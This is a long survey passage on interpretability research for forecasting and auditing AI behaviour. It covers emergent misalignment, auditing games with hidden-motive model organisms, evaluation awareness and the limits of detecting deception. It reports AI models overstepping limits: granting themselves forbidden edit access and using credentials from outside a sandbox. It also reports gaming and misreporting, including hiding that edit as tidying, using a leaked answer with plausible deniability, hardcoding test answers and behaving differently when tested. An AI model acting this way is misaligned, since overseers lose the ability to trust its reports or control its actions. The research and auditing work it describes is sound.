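A persona vector is most useful if the same direction matters whatever the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that this does not always hold for a related kind of direction, computed from models that are already misaligned. The models were trained on insecure code or on datasets from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al.), such as bad medical advice. In the model Olmo, the directions produced by medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those produced by medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). The model trained on medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.5%. Removing the medical-advice direction lowered this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

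Li and colleagues propose a different forecast, based on how much a new prompt resembles the training prompts. If h is the original model's activation at the end of the new prompt and μ is its average activation for the training prompts, then

distance = 1 − (h · μ) / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖).

They measured this distance for 822 real user prompts and then fine-tuned the models. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. Training data written as requests for advice also caused much more misalignment than the same content written as code.

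The figure of −0.73 makes individual prompts look more predictable than they are, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. It also comes from the layer that worked best, though many other layers showed the pattern. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a prompt, the harmfulness of the answers changed a great deal, and distance did not predict the change (correlations of −0.06 to −0.12). A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's answers did better, at 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it requires training the model first. A predictor by Zhang and colleagues, which explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment between questions, also requires this because it used activations from before fine-tuning but learned from scores measured afterwards.

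Li and colleagues also reject the persona account, because models that were told to be evil did not show the same relation with distance (their average correlation was −0.08). However, the correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and Olmo's was about the same whether it was told to be evil or fine-tuned on insecure code. Fine-tuning might also strengthen a persona mainly in contexts that resemble the training data, which would reconcile the two accounts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* considers the question open, since researchers have developed the rival explanations in settings too different to compare. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

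### Forecasts from a real preference dataset

Most of these experiments use datasets designed to produce unwanted behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead studied Dolci, a public dataset that developers use to train ordinary assistants, without specifying in advance any trait to look for. Dolci contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones.

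The team ran a sparse autoencoder on both answers in each pair and grouped features that tend to be active together. A feature scores +1 for a pair if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a refusal feature is active only in the chosen answer in 10 of 100 pairs about dangerous requests, and only in the rejected answer in 40. Its average score is −0.30. If its average in the rest of the dataset is −0.05, the difference is −0.25, and the forecast is that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the average elsewhere is necessary because chosen answers may activate more features just by being longer.

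Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed. More specific forecasts, about how answers to one kind of prompt would change, explained 58%. As predicted, the trained model complied with dangerous requests more often, and the team saw the same change in other models of up to 70 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B also became more sycophantic about users' physics theories and invented more web links on sensitive topics.

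These forecasts were made from real training data and are the best evidence so far that a model's internals can be used to predict the effects of training. However, the prompts used to compare feature changes came from Dolci itself, and the same autoencoder measured both the forecast and the outcome. Bhalla and colleagues also chose the most interesting behaviours to report, so their examples don't show how often such forecasts fail. A person who read enough of the physics answers would have noticed the flattery without the forecast. In emergent misalignment, the training answers contain no threats or plans to enslave anyone, so counting what distinguishes good answers from bad ones may not be enough to predict them.

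### Side effects that experts do not expect

Testing forecasts of surprising effects requires many examples, and researchers knew of only a few dozen. Ye and colleagues therefore automated the search. One of their methods starts with short descriptions of datasets, has a language model write about 150 examples from each, and fine-tunes a small model on them. It keeps the descriptions whose data look ordinary but produce an unwanted behaviour, alters them slightly and repeats the process. This and three other methods yielded 6,575 datasets that produce one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

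About 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five other models Ye and colleagues tried, so the effects don't depend only on quirks of one model. The most surprising datasets transferred less often, at 53%.

Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset caused 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets cause several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% from reading the data. Both scores need caution because 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, random guessing scored 12.5%, the researchers 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%.

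A language model that reads the training data is therefore the baseline for persona vectors and sparse autoencoders to beat. The collection would be a good test for them, although its datasets are small and artificial, many of the effects are modest, and some disappear when the model is trained again.

### Studying training as it happens

Most of the methods above compare a model before and after training. Stella Biderman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI must also study what happens during training. The title borrows a film-making phrase for leaving problems on set to be corrected in editing. In their view, AI developers do the same when they respond to bad behaviour with more fine-tuning instead of asking why it developed.

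One proposal is to measure progress by three abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, intervening when training is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the desired property. The proposed template for prediction is the scaling law, a formula that estimates a language model's final loss from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. Companies use such formulas to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going badly. Nothing comparable exists for honesty or sycophancy. Work on predicting memorisation is further along, and researchers can predict what a model will memorise better from a partly trained version of it than from a smaller, fully trained model. But nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise.

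Forecasters would mainly gain time to act. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early usually avoided emergent misalignment, but this helps only if developers can tell when to stop. They could, for example, track the toxic persona feature throughout a run and check whether its early rise predicts the final behaviour.

Studying many runs would also show which findings apply beyond a single model. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that the broad mechanism behind a behaviour can stay the same during training while the neurons that carry it out change. A forecast tied to particular neurons could then fail on the next version of the model. Biderman and colleagues also want theories that explain why training produces a behaviour. Someone can fit a curve to past runs without understanding them, but the curve may fail when developers change the training settings, as happened in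 the bracket experiment.

Researchers have made some progress in intervening in training and designing training data. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a multiple of an unwanted feature's score from the training reward, so the model gained less by learning it. With a similar adjustment in favour of refusals, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refused more harmful requests. But when they tried to prevent four narrower behaviours, only one, inventing links, fell by a statistically significant amount. *Patterning* (2026) starts from the desired behaviour and works out which training data would produce it. In several experiments, giving some examples more weight changed the model's internal structure as predicted.

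One objection is that companies will release models long before such a science exists, so safety researchers should concentrate on fixing the models they have. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary, but think these fixes will keep failing if nobody understands where the problems come from. Another objection is that training is too complex and random for theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics also make useful predictions about random processes. Both replies are reasonable, but extending the success of scaling laws to safety will take more than predicting loss accurately, since the broadly misaligned solution in Soligo's experiments had the lower loss.

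## Searching a model for unexpected behaviour before release

A model may surprise even developers who forecast the effects of training well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore audit their models before release, typically by sending prompts and reading the responses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small change to a prompt can greatly change the response, so auditors can easily miss behaviour that appears only in situations they didn't anticipate. Such behaviours are Olah's unknown problems, and tools that read a model's internals might reveal some of them.

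An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may have no serious problem or the auditors may have missed one. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have an unwanted behaviour. In an auditing game, investigators receive such a model without knowing what is wrong with it and try to find out.

### One motive behind dozens of habits

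Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 that much later work builds on. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. All of these habits came from a single hidden motive to get high scores from reward models, which automatically rate a model's answers during training. The team instilled this motive with documents that described the behaviour, then trained the model to conceal it.

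To win, investigators had to find the model's motive, and not only a habit such as putting chocolate in recipes. A forecaster would also want to know the motive, because it can be used to predict habits that nobody has yet observed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified the motive partly by inspecting the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activations.

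Anthropic has since explained that interpretability tools helped in this game by letting auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. This may not be possible in a real audit, because the behaviour might come from extremely rare data or from no particular data at all.

In 2026 Anthropic repeated the auditing game without giving auditors access to the training data. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, found the model's hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but auditors with the autoencoder still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the model did have a hidden motive.

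### AuditBench

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so comparing tools with human games is slow. AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent and the single target with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others write programs that return the expected test answers instead of solving the problem.

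Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, combining two methods of instilling it with two methods of hiding it. To instil it, they used either 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents that described the behaviour. To hide it, they used a program to try to extract confessions from Llama, then had another model rewrite those confessions to reveal nothing. The milder method trained Llama on the rewritten versions. The stricter method also penalised the original confessions, and models trained this way confessed less.

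The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and could use one other tool in each experiment. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. Ten guesses are generous, since the investigator could include common faults such as flattery without any evidence, but every tool had the same limit, so the comparison between tools is still fair.

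| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods. In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of a reply. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the target's answer. A helper model generates many different prompts for each method and returns all the results. Without the helper, the three methods did no better than ordinary chat (34.5% to 35.0%), so most of the benefit came from trying many varied prompts.

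User sampling was especially good at exposing a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When prompted to write users' messages, this model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

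White-box tools did help with some targets. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, and in 14 with an activation oracle. However, prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15.

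The training method had a large effect on how well the tools worked. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents whose behaviour was hidden by the milder method. They lowered it by nearly four percentage points for models whose behaviour was hidden by the stricter method. The hardest targets were models trained on conversations and hidden by the stricter method, on which 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone and the best gained only 2.1 points. The training method also affected the black-box tools, which made most of their gains on models trained on documents. Text completion succeeded on over 80% of those models, probably because continuing a document resembles the way they were trained.

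### Evidence that investigators did not use

A tool can reveal the right evidence without improving the audit if the investigator doesn't follow it up well. In the model that returned the answers a test expected, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator followed it with general questions about puzzles and code. Setting the model an impossible problem with visible tests instead would probably have exposed the cheating.

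Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. Investigators that read Petri's summaries tested the target themselves only about a third as often as those with chat alone. Some investigators hardly used their tool. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered text completion without a helper, the investigator never tried it.

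Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents become more capable. Their investigator was far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so a stronger one might get more from the same features. The experiment therefore measures how useful the tools were to one investigator more than how much information they extract.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. This is closer to the case Bostrom worried about, because the models' behaviour in the test is misleading.

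### Readable traces of narrow training

Success in these games may also depend on how researchers make the targets. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on one narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran models on 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they computed

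d = average of (h(after) − h(before)),

where h is the activation in a middle layer. They then translated d into related words, and also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions.

Both methods revealed what the training was about. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on only sequences of numbers. When the team added d and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response included "a cozy cat coffee". Models trained on false facts about baking produced text that resembled baking manuals.

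An agent based on GPT-5 used these readings to investigate 33 models. With up to five prompts, it identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of them. The best agent without the readings identified it for 39%, using 50 prompts. On finer details, the success rates were 30% with the readings and 1% without.

Minder and colleagues regard this success mainly as a warning about model organisms. They found few or no such traces of the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant. In narrow training, every example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its error by leaning towards that subject all the time. To test this explanation, they restored the original activation along d and left everything else alone. If u is d scaled to length 1, the new activation is

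h′ = h(after) − ((h(after) − h(before)) · u)u.

This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if d represents overfitting. Mixing the training data with unrelated text also weakened the traces. When there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. In some models, though, the mixture also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil.

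### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

A tool might do better on one model organism than another only because the first shows its behaviour more often. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. They then tried to identify the behaviour with four white-box tools.

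The results still varied widely. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of another model with the behaviour. The most realistic method worked the behaviour into data from the model's original training instead of adding a separate round of training afterwards. Oracles succeeded on only 10.8% of models made this way. The training methods did not rank consistently, although the realistic method and imitation often produced models that were harder to interpret.

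Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found. Across eight comparisons, it substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against mixing in chat data. It proposes several measures of realism that correlate with how easy a model is to audit, but acknowledges that developers could satisfy these measures without making the model realistic.

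Szablewski and colleagues also got their best results by comparing each model with a version from before the behaviour was trained in. A company auditing a frontier model may have no such version. It can use a version from earlier in training, but the differences will reflect everything the model has learned since.

These experiments used models with about a billion weights and harmless habits, so the percentages won't carry over to a frontier model. The important result is how much the same tool's results varied between behaviours that occur equally often. Given that variation, success on one set of implanted behaviours is weak evidence of how many natural ones the tool would find. The variation may also help explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from similar tools on natural behaviours.

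### Testing for a natural tendency

Kane and colleagues propose a method that does work on some natural behaviours, although it changes a model's weights instead of reading its activations. They reason that a model with a hidden tendency should need only a slight push to show it openly. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a random fraction p of the trainable weights to change. The result is

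R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) is how strongly the model then shows the behaviour and e(1) is the same score when all the trainable weights can change. A high R at a small p suggests that the tendency was already there.

One case is an open Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. The test prompts did not reveal this, and other researchers had found it only by searching a very large number of prompts. When 5% of the trainable weights could change, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the same search had not found. In a separate experiment, the method distinguished five model organisms from matching models without the hidden behaviours, after ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do so.

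An auditor using this method doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but still has to think of the behaviour and write examples of it. The examples can be approximate. For the AuditBench model that is sceptical of AI regulation, examples of dismissing safety checks and urging rapid deployment were close enough. The method is therefore useful for checking suspicions, but less useful for Olah's problem of failures that nobody has imagined. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

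### Signs of concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit something off limits, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. Features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" became active inside the model, and the autoencoder described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

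In another test, the model came across the answer to a numerical task in a database it was not supposed to read. It did not disclose this, and gave a confidence interval that was narrow, but not narrow enough to look suspicious. The autoencoder's description mentioned cheating with "plausible deniability".

Researchers could see the forbidden edit without any internal evidence, but the readings helped them decide whether the model was hiding it. This matters for a forecast because a model that merely tidies up will do so whether or not anyone is watching, while one that conceals its actions may leave less evidence where people are likely to look. The agreement between two tools is reassuring, but both read the same model's activations and could share a mistake. Anthropic said such cover-ups were extremely rare, and these cases appear to come only from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic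 was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The same tool suggests that Claude models suspect they are being tested more often than their output shows. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. Both this rate and the rate on the coding test SWE-bench Verified are far above the rate in real conversations, which is less than 1%.

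The real conversations came from users of Claude's chat website who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, while both tests involved coding. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between coding and chatting. Comparing the tests with real coding jobs would be fairer.

The rates in the two coding tests are at least of the same order of magnitude as those from the probe that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that researchers also suppressed that model's internal representations of awareness of being tested to see whether its behaviour changed. This check is more useful than measuring awareness alone, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

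The question has become more pressing with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Help Net Security reports that, in over 1,800 scenarios run in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. As with OpenAI's Astra, better behaviour came with more frequent suspicion of being tested.

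Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with an AI investigator that had interpretability tools and a judge that scored each audit record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of records, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's system card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

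A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let a be the share of records in which awareness affects the model's choices, m₁ the rate of misbehaviour in those records and m₀ the rate in the others. The rate in the whole audit is then

am₁ + (1 − a)m₀.

Suppose awareness affects the model's choices in a fraction a = 0.43 of the audit records, the model never misbehaves in those records, and real use resembles the rest. The real rate of misbehaviour would then be 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times the rate in the audit. But the model may become suspicious mainly in the most tempting scenarios, which would leave the mild ones in the remaining records. The correction could then be much larger.

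A tentative outside experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told that its behaviour is being measured, at least in one environment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when it was told in the prompt that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Researchers could use internal readings to help estimate how often a model reaches the same conclusion without being told. But Kumari reports that Anthropic considers its measures of evaluation awareness imperfect, and that models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe.

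### Internal evidence and release decisions

Anthropic's published assessments use evidence from a model's internals mainly to interpret behaviour that other tests have already found. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while taking them. This made the finding more worrying, but Anthropic still released the model.

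Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to think that its models have no severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. They are its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training its models received and the results of its alignment assessment. Interpretability contributes to the assessment. The company also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

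When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to models' behaviour in recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept the assessment at "low" for Opus 5.5 in September. It also assessed the risk from the 5.2 models as low, drawing on interpretability, monitoring during training, external testing and reviews of internal use.

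It is unclear whether reading a model's internals has ever stopped or delayed a release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but it attributed the risk from such models mainly to their greater capabilities, and the signs of concealment came from versions it had already improved. Reading internals has affected the models, however. For example, it helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages.

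OpenAI's stated precautions for GPT-6 Astra rely heavily on observing the model's behaviour and written reasoning. OpenAI requires new models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them, and monitors everything they do, including their reasoning. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits its alignment tests, and it found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that it was aligned. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools. This may catch misbehaviour after release, but it doesn't establish beforehand whether the model is aligned.

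Internal evidence would have a clearer role if companies said in advance which readings would delay a release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Anthropic's newest models is low, but complains that judgements about small increases in risk depend on "vibes". He asks what score on the biology tests would have triggered stricter safeguards. The same could be asked of evaluation awareness, which rose from 35% to 43% between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 while Anthropic's overall assessment stayed the same.

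## Limits on forecasting behaviour in new environments

Developers audit a model before release to forecast what it will do afterwards, often in environments where it has never been used. Some researchers think that even much better transparency tools would often fail at this.

### Systems without a shortcut

Peter S. Park argued in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) that an advanced AI agent and its environment will probably form a computationally irreducible system. In such a system, nobody can find out a future state without working through all the steps in between. Many simpler systems do have a shortcut. If a quantity x doubles at every step, its value after t steps is

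x(t) = 2ᵗ × x(0),

so anyone can calculate the thousandth value without the 999 before it. Astronomers can similarly calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead. Ecologists usually have no such formula for a forest, because many species interact, they create new habitats as they go, and it is hard to list beforehand which features of a habitat will matter. Park expects the same to be true of AI agents at work in the world.

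If Park is right, running an agent in a fully known environment is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour there, and studying its internals provides no shortcut. He compares detailed interpretability with the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, and blames irreducibility for its failure. Commenters on the essay thought poor management was at least as plausible an explanation. They also pointed out that networks are much easier to study than brains, because researchers know all the wiring, can read every activation exactly and can repeat an experiment on identical copies.

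Park concedes that simplified models can make reliable predictions of limited scope. Nobody can calculate the path of every molecule in a gas, but its pressure follows a simple law because the differences between molecules average out. One commenter replies that interpretability is meant to provide such coarse forecasts. He imagines a chess program that consists of a single neural network. Nobody could predict its moves without running it, but someone who discovered that it searched through possible moves and gave winning positions a high value could expect, before its first game, that it would play well. Another commenter objects that Park's argument implies that people are unpredictable too, although we predict them quite well from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agrees, but says it would be hard to identify those goals from a person's brain.

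The reply works better for some forecasts than for others. Irreducibility mainly rules out forecasts of an agent's exact actions, which hardly anyone needs. The rate at which a coding agent tampers with tests is an average over many jobs, like the pressure of a gas, and OpenAI's replay method already forecasts such rates fairly well. A single catastrophic act is harder to forecast because it can depend on details that don't average out.

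*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* makes the related argument that an observer can't predict all the actions of a more intelligent agent. An agent chooses its actions using its model of the world, and a more intelligent agent has a better model. The observer would need an equally good model to predict everything the agent does. Again, the argument rules out only detailed predictions, since a weak chess player can safely predict that a grandmaster will win. It also assumes that observers have to rely on their own model of the world, whereas transparency tools might let them read the agent's.

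The essay therefore considers predicting an agent's goals instead, but argues that these predictions must become more accurate as agents become more capable. A weak agent with a slightly wrong goal does little damage, but a very capable one may pursue that goal so far that it sacrifices everything the goal leaves out. This is a good reason to want precise knowledge of a system's goals, and it raises the question of how an auditor could be sure that a model has no other goals.

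### Showing that nothing dangerous is there

Developers now discover jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that looking inside models might allow developers to block all jailbreaks systematically. Many people in AI safety similarly argue that a deceptive AI can say whatever its developers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations.

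Nanda used to accept this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks its proponents are right about the deep flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally deep ones in interpretability. Current tools miss part of what happens in a model, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and half-learned special cases alongside their tidier mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would belong to the tidier part, but he isn't sure.

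Nanda thinks the hardest problem is proving a negative, since an auditor who finds no deceptive mechanism may have missed one. He asks whether it would be enough to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. Let s be the chance that an audit finds the mechanism if it exists, and f the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a dangerous mechanism is

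0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9(1 − f)].

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains the mechanism an audit is looking for. Suppose also that the audit detects the mechanism 15% of the time when it is present, about the best success rate in Anthropic's 2026 auditing game, and falsely reports it 1% of the time when it is absent. A clean result then lowers the probability only to 8.7%, while a positive result raises it to 62.5%. For a clean result to lower the probability to about 1%, the detection rate would have to be 90%. Nobody knows the detection rate for mechanisms that arise naturally, and success rates on implanted ones vary too much to provide a good estimate.

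A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything dangerous in it. They would then face an engineering task instead of having to prove that the model contained nothing dangerous. One reply was that existing explanations cover only tiny parts of a model, and account for at most about half of those parts. Another was that researchers might think they understood a part when they didn't. For example, a feature may not mean quite what its label suggests, and its exact strength could carry extra information. Even if each rule made sense on its own, many rules combined might do something unexpected.

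Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth investing in, as one layer of defence among several. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a probe misses 50%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1,

or 10% of dangerous models. If the probe fails on every model that fools the tests, it adds nothing. A weak tool can therefore be valuable if it fails for different reasons from the others. Nanda suggests using cheap probes as a first check and following up with more expensive methods when a probe raises an alarm. He also suggests using internals to improve behavioural tests, for instance by steering a model to believe it isn't being tested.

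He doesn't expect such a combination to be highly reliable, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He makes an exception for a future in which huge numbers of AI systems do interpretability research, because he finds the results too hard to predict. Such systems could, for example, inspect every feature of a model in detail. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons (Tigges and colleagues), so the amount of human labour may soon matter less than whether anyone can check the results.

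### Tools that work only on familiar data

Layers of defence don't help much if several of them fail at once in a new situation. A transparency tool is built from data, usually the model's activations on familiar text. On unfamiliar input, the model's behaviour can change and the tool can become less accurate at the same time.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this with sparse autoencoders. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights. The training data included ordinary harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks added, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a question about the number of words in a dangerous instruction. They then tested the classifiers on requests from different datasets, with other jailbreaks and other kinds of harmless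 requests that looked harmful.

A linear probe on the whole activation did better on the new data than classifiers that used only a few autoencoder features. The team had expected the opposite, because classifiers with few features would have less opportunity to learn coincidences. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones, where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier with about 20 autoencoder features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. No single feature was enough to fit the training data.

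One reason was that the autoencoders lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. Anyone who tested only on familiar prompts would have thought the loss negligible. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the loss on new prompts only to 0.039. Another explanation Smith and colleagues consider is that "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts.

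The autoencoders did help find a flaw in the data. One feature seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify such coincidences about as well. The DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda, who called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) the team's later decision to choose projects by whether they make measurable progress on safety-related tasks.

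The linear probe's success shows that a tool can work on new data. But the team knew about the new jailbreaks, and probes have failed under smaller changes, such as the new currency in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Some attention heads in the bracket models even changed what they attended to on new strings. Developers can test a tool on several unfamiliar kinds of data before they rely on it, but they can't test it on kinds that nobody has imagined, which is where they would most like it to work.

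### Plausible explanations of random networks

A tool may also find something that is not there. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time identified parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made so many comparisons that some appeared significant by chance.

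*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research. Heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends applying a method to many randomised copies of a network as well as to the trained one. If there are B randomised copies, then

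p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

A small p means the result would be unlikely if the network had learned nothing relevant. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One test used probes to read from BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on randomised copies of BERT. The words of a review reveal a lot about its verdict, and some of that information is preserved even in a random network. The probe may be a useful classifier of reviews, but its accuracy is not evidence that BERT has learned to represent opinions. However, probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies in the middle layers, and in another model, probes for the location of places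 did clearly better than those on random copies in the final layers.

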